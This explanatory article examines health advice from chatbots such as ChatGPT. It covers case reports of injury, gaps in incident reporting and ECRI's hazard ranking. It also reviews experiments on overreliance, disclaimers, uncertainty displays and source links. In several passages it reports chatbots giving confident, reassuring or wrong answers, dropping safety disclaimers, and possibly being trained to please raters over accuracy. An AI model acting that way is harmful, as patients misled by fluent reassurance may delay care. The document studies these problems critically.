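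He asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation, the procedure he had undergone. ChatGPT said it was, listed possible causes that didn't include a stroke, and told him it was important to inform his physician. It ended by reassuring him that such disturbances are temporary in most cases. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance. Doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, which is a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. Scans showed no sign of a new stroke, and he went home after two days with no lasting problems.

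"Caused by ChatGPT" is a strong claim for this case. A doctor had reassured the patient first, and the patient then disregarded both that doctor's instruction about what to do if the symptoms returned and ChatGPT's advice to tell his physician. But he had found the doctor's explanation "partly incomprehensible" and praised the chatbot's as precise and understandable, so the clarity of ChatGPT's answer does seem to have helped keep him at home. The wording of his question also mattered. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the disturbances could be a stroke, it acknowledged the possibility and warned against delaying medical care.

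Vice left out the doctor's reassurance and ChatGPT's advice to contact a physician. It also wrote that the man waited too long and then suffered a mini-stroke that immediate care could have prevented. In the case report, the suspicious episodes began before he consulted ChatGPT, and by waiting he lost a day in which doctors could have examined him and adjusted his treatment. The delay was dangerous because a mini-stroke can come before a full stroke, but he didn't have a full stroke.

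Less is known about the case of a Moroccan man who asked ChatGPT about a cauliflower-like growth near his anus. According to Vice, the chatbot mentioned haemorrhoids and suggested elastic ligation, a procedure that cuts off the blood supply with a rubber band. He tried it himself with thread and arrived at hospital in agony. Doctors removed the growth, a genital wart three centimetres across. Vice doesn't quote the conversation, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT suggested that he do the procedure himself or named a treatment that a doctor might offer.

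### What these cases can and can't show

A good case report can show that an injury happened and how. In the Swiss case, the patient asked a narrow question, received a mostly accurate answer and acted on its most comforting sentence. His case isn't simply overreliance, because he also ignored sound advice in the same answer. The man with bromide poisoning had a mistaken goal, and the chatbot apparently helped him pursue it without asking why. A physician grading either answer on a spreadsheet, as in the MIT study, might well have missed the danger, because it came from what the patient wanted to do.

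Case reports can't show how often any of this happens, because doctors write them and journals publish them when a case is unusual. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to report, but a doctor is unlikely to write a paper about someone who waited three days with an infected finger because of a chatbot's advice. The published cases may therefore misrepresent both the kinds of harm and the amount. They also involve old models. The bromide patient had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and newer versions might respond differently.

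A small number of published cases is consistent with very different rates of injury. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed one in every million people who consulted it about their health each day. At 40 million people a day, that would be 40 victims a day, or about 14,600 a year. Even if they were all American adults, a random survey of 5,500 people would probably include none of them. If the rate were a hundred times lower, there would be about 146 victims a year, and medical journals might still publish a similar number of cases.

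News stories and lawsuits add more recent allegations, with even less detail about cause. Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irishman, consulted ChatGPT about a sore throat. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), it reassured him that cancer was unlikely, he put off seeing a doctor, and months later he learned he had late-stage cancer of the oesophagus. Cancer is indeed unlikely for most people of his age with a sore throat, but a reassuring answer can still be disastrous for the person who reads it unless it also explains when to see a doctor. In the United States, a Florida pastor has sued over what 9to5Mac describes as advice from ChatGPT to ignore the symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. That is so far an allegation, but a court may be able to examine the conversation itself, which the bromide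 patient's doctors could not.

### Why nobody is counting

Matthew DeVerna of Stanford University and three colleagues argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) that the lack of figures is itself a danger. They point out that other kinds of health advice leave evidence. Doctors write their advice in the patient's records. A drug that hurts someone can prompt an adverse-event report, and enough reports may reveal a pattern that no single doctor could have noticed. A misleading advertisement stays in public view, where a regulator can find it.

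A conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company. Researchers can't collect these conversations from the companies, and doctors learn of them only if patients mention them. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect the answer with a diagnosis that comes months later, because nothing in a fluent, confident answer shows that it was wrong. DeVerna and colleagues expect such harm to be even less visible among people with little access to care, whom researchers study less and doctors see less often.

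DeVerna and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that no record exists outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting harm. The Swiss patient's doctors printed part of his conversation. The AI Incident Database, a public website that accepts reports from anyone, reproduces the bromide case report, and the OECD runs a similar monitor, whose entry on Tierney has an AI-written summary. But these collections aren't equivalent to the reporting systems for medicines, because they depend on somebody noticing and publicising a link between the chatbot and the harm, and they have no clinical staff to investigate whether the chatbot was at fault. Uncertainty also tends to drop out of accounts of famous cases, even in academic writing. DeVerna and colleagues write that the bromide patient was "following advice from the AI chatbot", although they quote his doctors' statement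 that the exact output will never be known.

The lack of records is also not evidence that the hidden harm is large, because the emergencies that chatbots caught and the millions of conversations that made no difference went unrecorded too. DeVerna and colleagues establish that a serious problem could grow for a long time before anyone outside the companies saw it.

DeVerna and colleagues first propose that users have a legal right to their own health conversations, so that they can show a doctor what they read. Companies should also report harmful exchanges, including those they flag internally, to a system like the one for drug side effects. Because a company that reports on itself also decides what counts as harm, they argue that independent researchers should be able to study chatbots in use, in every language the chatbots serve. They admit that this will be difficult. The European Union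 already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, and compliance has fallen well short of the law. More access to health conversations would also create privacy risks, and 77% of the adults in KFF's March poll were already worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

It is just as unclear who is responsible for the harm. A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice, and DeVerna and colleagues want US legislators to extend that liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance. They cite a preliminary ruling from May 2026 in which a Munich court treated the statements in Google's AI search summaries as Google's own. The court rejected the argument that telling users to verify the results frees Google of responsibility. That dispute was about publishers' reputations, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat a medical injury.

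More simply, and without a new law, emergency departments could ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming in and what it had recommended. This would miss everyone who stayed at home, but it would count both the people who came too late because of a chatbot's advice and those who came in time because of it.

### Why ECRI ranked chatbots first

In January 2026, the US patient safety organisation ECRI named the misuse of AI chatbots the year's top health technology hazard. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains that patients and clinicians increasingly use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although they are not regulated as medical devices or validated for health care. ECRI's experts say chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

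ECRI's list shows the hazards that ECRI considers most urgent, "not necessarily those known to cause the most frequent or severe incidents", according to *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency. ECRI selects its topics using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests. The second-ranked hazard, being unprepared for a sudden loss of computer systems, is also a warning about what could happen.

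ECRI's main example also came from a test. Its staff asked a chatbot whether a return electrode, a pad that carries current safely away from the body during electrosurgery, could go over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said it could. Following that advice could have caused burns, but nobody did, and a member of a surgical team would ask this question, not a patient at home. ECRI tested only general-purpose chatbots, not products designed for health such as ChatGPT Health. According to the Betsy Lehman Center, ECRI does not claim that chatbots are inherently dangerous, and recommends them more for learning than for making decisions.

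The ranking is a well-informed judgement that a widespread and unregulated habit deserves attention now, but it is not evidence that chatbots injure more patients than lower-ranked hazards such as falsified medical products, which came third.

### What people gain from asking

People consult chatbots about their health for mostly practical reasons. In KFF's poll, 65% of people who used chatbots for health said a major reason was wanting quick or immediate information. Other major reasons were wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider (41%), feeling more comfortable asking in private (36%), and having received test results before they could discuss them with anyone (28%).

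Some patients credit a chatbot with saving their lives. WYSU's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) describes how Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap to find red spots all over her legs. An exchange with ChatGPT led her to seek emergency care, and doctors diagnosed a rare bleeding disorder. Her story shows that a chatbot can get someone to hospital in time, but as with the injuries, a single case doesn't show how often this happens. She might also have gone without ChatGPT, after a web search or a call to a friend.

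Benefits that don't make headlines are probably more common. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a 2026 interview study, some patients described using AI to prepare for appointments and work out which questions to ask. One doctor told a patient that he used such tools himself when necessary, while another reportedly threw a patient's printout down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. Other patients used what they had learned but didn't say where it came from, for fear of seeming disrespectful. A doctor who ridicules a patient for consulting a chatbot may lose the chance to correct its mistakes.

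Adam Rodman, the Harvard physician who recommends chatbots for preparing for appointments, recalls in Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026) that patients began arriving with sometimes dubious information from "Dr. Google" in the late 2000s. He thinks AI can help patients who know how and when to use it safely. Bad health information online is much older than ChatGPT, so a fair assessment has to compare chatbots with what people would have read instead. In the Oxford trial, people did at least as well with their usual sources as with a chatbot. But that comparison is becoming harder to make, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so people who avoid chatbots may still read an AI's answer.

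Others have no professional they can turn to instead. In a KFF survey, 32% of AI health users with household incomes below $40,000 said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for using AI. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. DeVerna and colleagues accept that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for such people, but they worry that cheap chatbots could weaken the incentive to provide human care, and that the people with the fewest alternatives will get the worst answers. They cite research in which chatbots answered health questions substantially less accurately and less consistently in other languages than in English.

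## Why are errors hard to spot, and what helps people spot them?

Patients with nobody else to ask must judge a chatbot's answer themselves. Experiments suggest that errors are hard to spot because patients lack the knowledge to check the answer, the answer is easy to read and sounds confident, and checking takes effort. Most remedies researchers have tested lower trust without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Links to sources worked better, and in one experiment so did a simple reminder to verify the answer.

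### Looking something up is not the same as checking it

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US adults eight hard medical questions. Each question came with two possible answers and a reply that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the eight replies were wrong. The participants had university degrees and experience with LLMs, but none worked in medicine. They could open the links in each reply or search Google in a panel on the same page.

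A quarter of the participants saw the replies with nothing added. They agreed with 83% of the right replies and 52% of the wrong ones. Overall, 66% of their answers were correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing. One participant in the study described checking carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

The researchers chose questions that popular search engines can't readily answer, so people may be better at spotting errors in answers to everyday questions. But a search helps only if someone knows what to look for. The Swiss patient with double vision could have found an accurate page about the after-effects of his heart procedure and still not learned that he might be having a stroke.

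Participants rated their confidence in the LLM's reply at 4.20 out of 5 when it was right and 2.80 when it was wrong. Their confidence in their own final answers fell much less, from 4.48 to 4.08. They evidently doubted the wrong replies without knowing the right answers, yet they were still fairly sure of what they chose.

### Weak answers are as easy to read as good ones

In Experiment 2 of the MIT study, participants found GPT-3's good and weak answers about equally easy to understand, and both much easier than the doctors'. The gap was smaller but still significant in Experiment 1, where participants rated their understanding at 4.53 for the good AI answers, 4.56 for the weak ones and 4.32 for the doctors'.

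Clarity can help a reader spot errors only if right answers are clearer than wrong ones. GPT-3's weak answers were slightly less clear than its good ones in one experiment and slightly clearer in the other. A reader who judged accuracy by clarity would have marked down the doctors' answers and learned almost nothing about which of GPT-3's answers to doubt.

The computer analysis that Shekar and colleagues used to rule out an effect of language is a poor measure of clarity. Its sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, depends on how positive or negative the words are. It averaged 0.03 for the doctors, −0.13 for the good AI answers and 0.05 for the weak ones (p = 0.11). For readability they used the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

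206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher readability score means easier text, and a score below 30 usually counts as very difficult. The doctors' answers averaged 24.6, the good AI answers 20.8 and the weak AI answers 30.4 (p = 0.25). The answers that participants in Experiment 2 found easiest to understand therefore had the worst score, so the formula evidently doesn't measure what made them clear. The team could use its existing data to test whether clarity explains the extra trust, by checking whether participants put more trust in the answers they understood better within each class.

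An experiment that deliberately varied the text gives stronger evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious LLM, some with an explanation and some without. People relied more on answers with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong, and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

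Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation at all. So at least some people were reading the explanations, not just noticing that there was one. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, which is true of few medical errors. For example, GPT-3's claim that lung reduction surgery might help with air trapped under the skin is consistent, so only someone who knows what the surgery is for would notice the mistake.

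LLMs explain themselves by default, probably because people like explanations. Kim and colleagues point out that companies often train models on human ratings, and that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. If the raters can't tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one, this training could reward both.

### A confident tone

The wording of an answer can have an enormous effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

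| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4, so each may come from only about 25 judgements, but the difference between the first and last phrases is far too large for the small sample to matter. The third phrase does not express certainty, yet most people still relied on the answer.

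LLMs often sound confident when they are wrong, so a confident tone is not a reliable sign that an answer is right. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods for estimating an LLM's certainty often give high scores to wrong answers. The physicians who rated the MIT study's answers blind also judged GPT-3's claims to be roughly as strong as the doctors'. A doctor's confidence is a better guide, because doctors who aren't sure often hesitate or suggest a test, and patients have learned to listen for that.

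### Checking takes effort

In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants could search Google on the same page as the LLM's replies. Those who saw plain replies searched for only about 34% of the questions, and those who saw the LLM's reasoning as a diagram, with a certainty score for each step, searched for 25%. One person in the diagram group explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information". The diagram was meant to encourage scrutiny, but some people seem to have relied on it instead of checking the answers.

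Proper checking may require a phone call, a fee or a day off work, and patients often use a chatbot to avoid these. Patients who have just read that a symptom is harmless also have the least reason to check. But people who did check often got the answer wrong, so laziness can't be the main explanation for missed errors.

### What should a remedy achieve?

If people respond to overtrust by trusting every AI answer less, they will also reject more of the good ones. Yarza Navarro-Schär writes that calibrated trust develops when people get enough information to lower their trust where a system does badly and raise it where it does well. For single answers, this means following most of the right advice and little of the wrong advice. Matching trust to the chatbot's average accuracy isn't enough, because a person can do that and still follow every mistake.

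A test of a remedy therefore has to measure both shares. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* with 400 people, who each answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test. They gave a first answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about half the time, and then answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out from the argument.

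The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last column shows sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory, calculated the same way as for the MIT participants. It is 0 when people follow right and wrong advice equally often.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
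| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

All three changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice. With highlighting, though, they also followed right advice less often, by 14 points, which cancelled most of the benefit. A researcher who had tested only wrong advice would have called highlighting a clear success. (The drop for right advice was not significant, so its true size is uncertain.)

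Bo and colleagues sum up each row differently, by dividing the share of right advice people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. This ratio can be misleading. Someone who followed 10% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice would have an excellent ratio of 5, but would be rejecting 90% of the right advice. In medicine, where a missed emergency is much worse than a needless appointment, it may be worth losing some right advice to avoid wrong advice. How much is worth losing depends on what the advice is about, so no single number works for every case.

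### Disclaimers have nearly disappeared from the answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions, three times each, to LLMs released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with an explicit warning that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025.

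The first figure comes from only GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the last is an average of four models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also didn't always give disclaimers where people needed them. It included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and drug interactions.

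Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a warning, though it may help a patient more than a statement about what the model is. They also reached the models through a programming interface, so they didn't see the permanent line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen in products such as ChatGPT. The warning inside the answer is the one that has gone, and people are more likely to read it there.

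Pataranutaporn, who helped lead the MIT study, told O'Donnell that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. He also objected to leaving the judgement to users, because doing so frees companies from the obligation to give correct advice.

Of the changes Bo and colleagues tested, only the simplest, a reminder to verify, significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed (p = 0.04). It asked people to check the information and adapt it to their own problem, because the LLM might not know their circumstances. The reminder didn't significantly improve that ratio in a second task, in which the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. People who saw it in that task gave the advice less weight on average. One result just under the significance threshold, among several comparisons, is weak evidence on which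 to base a policy. People also saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade as people get used to it.

A disclaimer can even have the opposite effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of advice. They generally trusted the advice even when it carried a disclaimer, and some took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and knew its limits. But a disclaimer that appears under every answer gives no information about whether a particular answer is reliable.

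The basic weakness of a fixed disclaimer is that it applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell them apart unless it gets them to check. Sharma and colleagues propose disclaimers that adapt to how serious the question is. These would at least show people which answers most need checking, though not which ones are wrong.

### Can the chatbot tell people when it is unsure?

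A warning that appeared only on doubtful answers would be much more useful. Given how strongly people react to "I'm not sure", a chatbot that hedged when it was wrong and not when it was right could prevent most overreliance. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing uncertainty, using the LLM's own estimates:

| What participants saw | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Correct answers overall | Sensitivity (d′) |
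|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% | 0.9 |
| One score for the whole reply | 77% | 55% | 62% | 0.6 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% | 0.9 |
| A score for each word, shown by colour | 89% | 57% | 65% | 1.0 |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Colouring the words made people agree with the LLM more often, including when it was wrong. Perhaps the uncoloured words looked as if somebody had approved them. The other two displays made people less confident in their answers.

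The most likely reason is that the scores were poor. The researchers deliberately kept scores that were too high for wrong replies, because real systems produce such scores. Also, few readers would guess that the colours show how likely the LLM was to choose a particular word. That likelihood can be low just because two words for the same thing would fit, and it can be high even when the claim is false.

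So these results are evidence against the scores available for this experiment more than against the idea. Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Links to sources

A link lets readers check whether a trustworthy page supports a claim, even if they can't judge the claim themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, half of the answers came with links. People relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when there were links. Explanations increased reliance on right answers by more than links did, but they did not reduce reliance on wrong answers.

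This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but links have limits. Every reply in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues included links, and people still agreed with about half of the wrong replies. The questions were harder to look up, and some of the links were irrelevant or broken. A few participants reasonably took a broken link as a clue that the LLM had made a mistake. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on links. A list of sources doesn't help those people check an answer, and it could make a bad one look well researched.

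### Deciding before reading the answer

Another approach is to have people write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two and may notice where they differ. Shekar and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others on such techniques, called cognitive forcing functions, which can reduce overreliance.

Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing any advice, because the researchers wanted people to engage with the task. They think showing advice together with the question makes overreliance artificially high. Even so, people who saw plain advice gave up their own answer for a wrong one 56% of the time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show whether answering first helped.

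In the German trial of ChatGPT's advice on where to seek care, people also decided before seeing the advice, and most of them then kept their decision. That trial didn't have a comparison group to test the effect of deciding first either. But it illustrates the danger that committing to a view can keep people from following good advice as well as bad.

Thinking first also helps most when reasoning can reveal the error. Bo and colleagues chose logic puzzles because anyone can reason about them, and left out questions that depend on specialist knowledge, as many medical questions do. A patient might benefit more from deciding in advance what to do than from trying to diagnose the problem. Had the Swiss patient committed to following his doctor's instructions if the double vision returned, a reassuring answer from ChatGPT would have mattered less.

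Bo and colleagues found that participants' confidence on the logic questions rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. This is another reason not to rely on people's own sense of whether they have judged well.

### Teaching people what goes wrong

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 384 US adults a series of cards, each describing a risk of using LLMs and giving an example of a bad answer with an explanation of what was wrong with it. Another 116 people saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes". Everyone then read five health conversations with ChatGPT.

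The cards lowered trust in LLMs for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, even though all the examples concerned health. Explaining how LLMs produce such errors made no clear further difference (p = 0.07). People who had read the cards leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but still preferred an LLM for company when they felt lonely.

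We don't know whether participants became better judges, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test them on right and wrong answers. The researchers asked them to rate their confidence in deciding when to use an LLM. The average rating was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that wasn't significant. Zhou and colleagues had hoped the cards would increase confidence, and they consider the lack of an increase a shortcoming.

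That seems too harsh. Among the people who saw no cards, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were the most certain about when to rely on them. Greater confidence is the last thing this group needs. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people, which looks like an improvement. (The test of knowledge had only two questions, so the comparison is rough.)

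In comments about the examples, one person wrote that some answers had seemed "fine before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Another decided that AI couldn't be trusted. Many concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. A series of bad examples gives people no reason to accept a good answer, so practice on a mixture of good and bad answers, with corrections, might teach them more.

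### Can a doctor catch the errors instead?

Shekar and colleagues want a physician, at a minimum, to filter out inaccurate information and inappropriate advice before it reaches a patient. This would help with patients' lack of medical knowledge. But in Experiment 3, people trusted answers labelled "doctor assisted by AI" no more than answers labelled "AI", which seemed to the team to contradict the idea of combining a doctor's trustworthiness with an AI's thoroughness.

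The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a doctor reviews an answer to make it safer, and removing mistakes is worthwhile even if the patient's trust stays the same. Participants also had no reason to trust the labeled answers more, since the label didn't explain whether the doctor had checked every sentence or just sent the answer. In fact, no doctor had reviewed any of GPT-3's answers for patients, so trusting them more because of the label would have been overtrust. Shekar and colleagues suspect that trust would depend on exactly how the doctor and the AI worked together.

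Physicians also miss AI errors, which is a more serious objection. In the Pakistani trial, physicians with training in LLMs probably ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong. If doctors reviewing a chatbot's answers caught the same share of its mistakes, a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time would give patients a wrong answer 1.9% of the time. That would be a substantial improvement, but patients who believed a doctor had checked everything might take less care themselves.

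There are also too few doctors to check every answer. ChatGPT answers health questions from 40 million people every day. If each person asked one question and a doctor spent one minute checking each answer, the work would occupy about 83,000 doctors for eight hours a day. Shekar and colleagues accept that expert supervision isn't always feasible. Review is more realistic for hospitals that use AI to draft replies to their own patients, since doctors would otherwise write those replies themselves.

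Such a hospital could also test how well its doctors review drafts by occasionally inserting a known error, counting how often the doctors catch it, and making sure the altered draft never reaches the patient. It would need to count the good drafts they reject too, because a doctor who rewrites every draft would catch every error but save no time.
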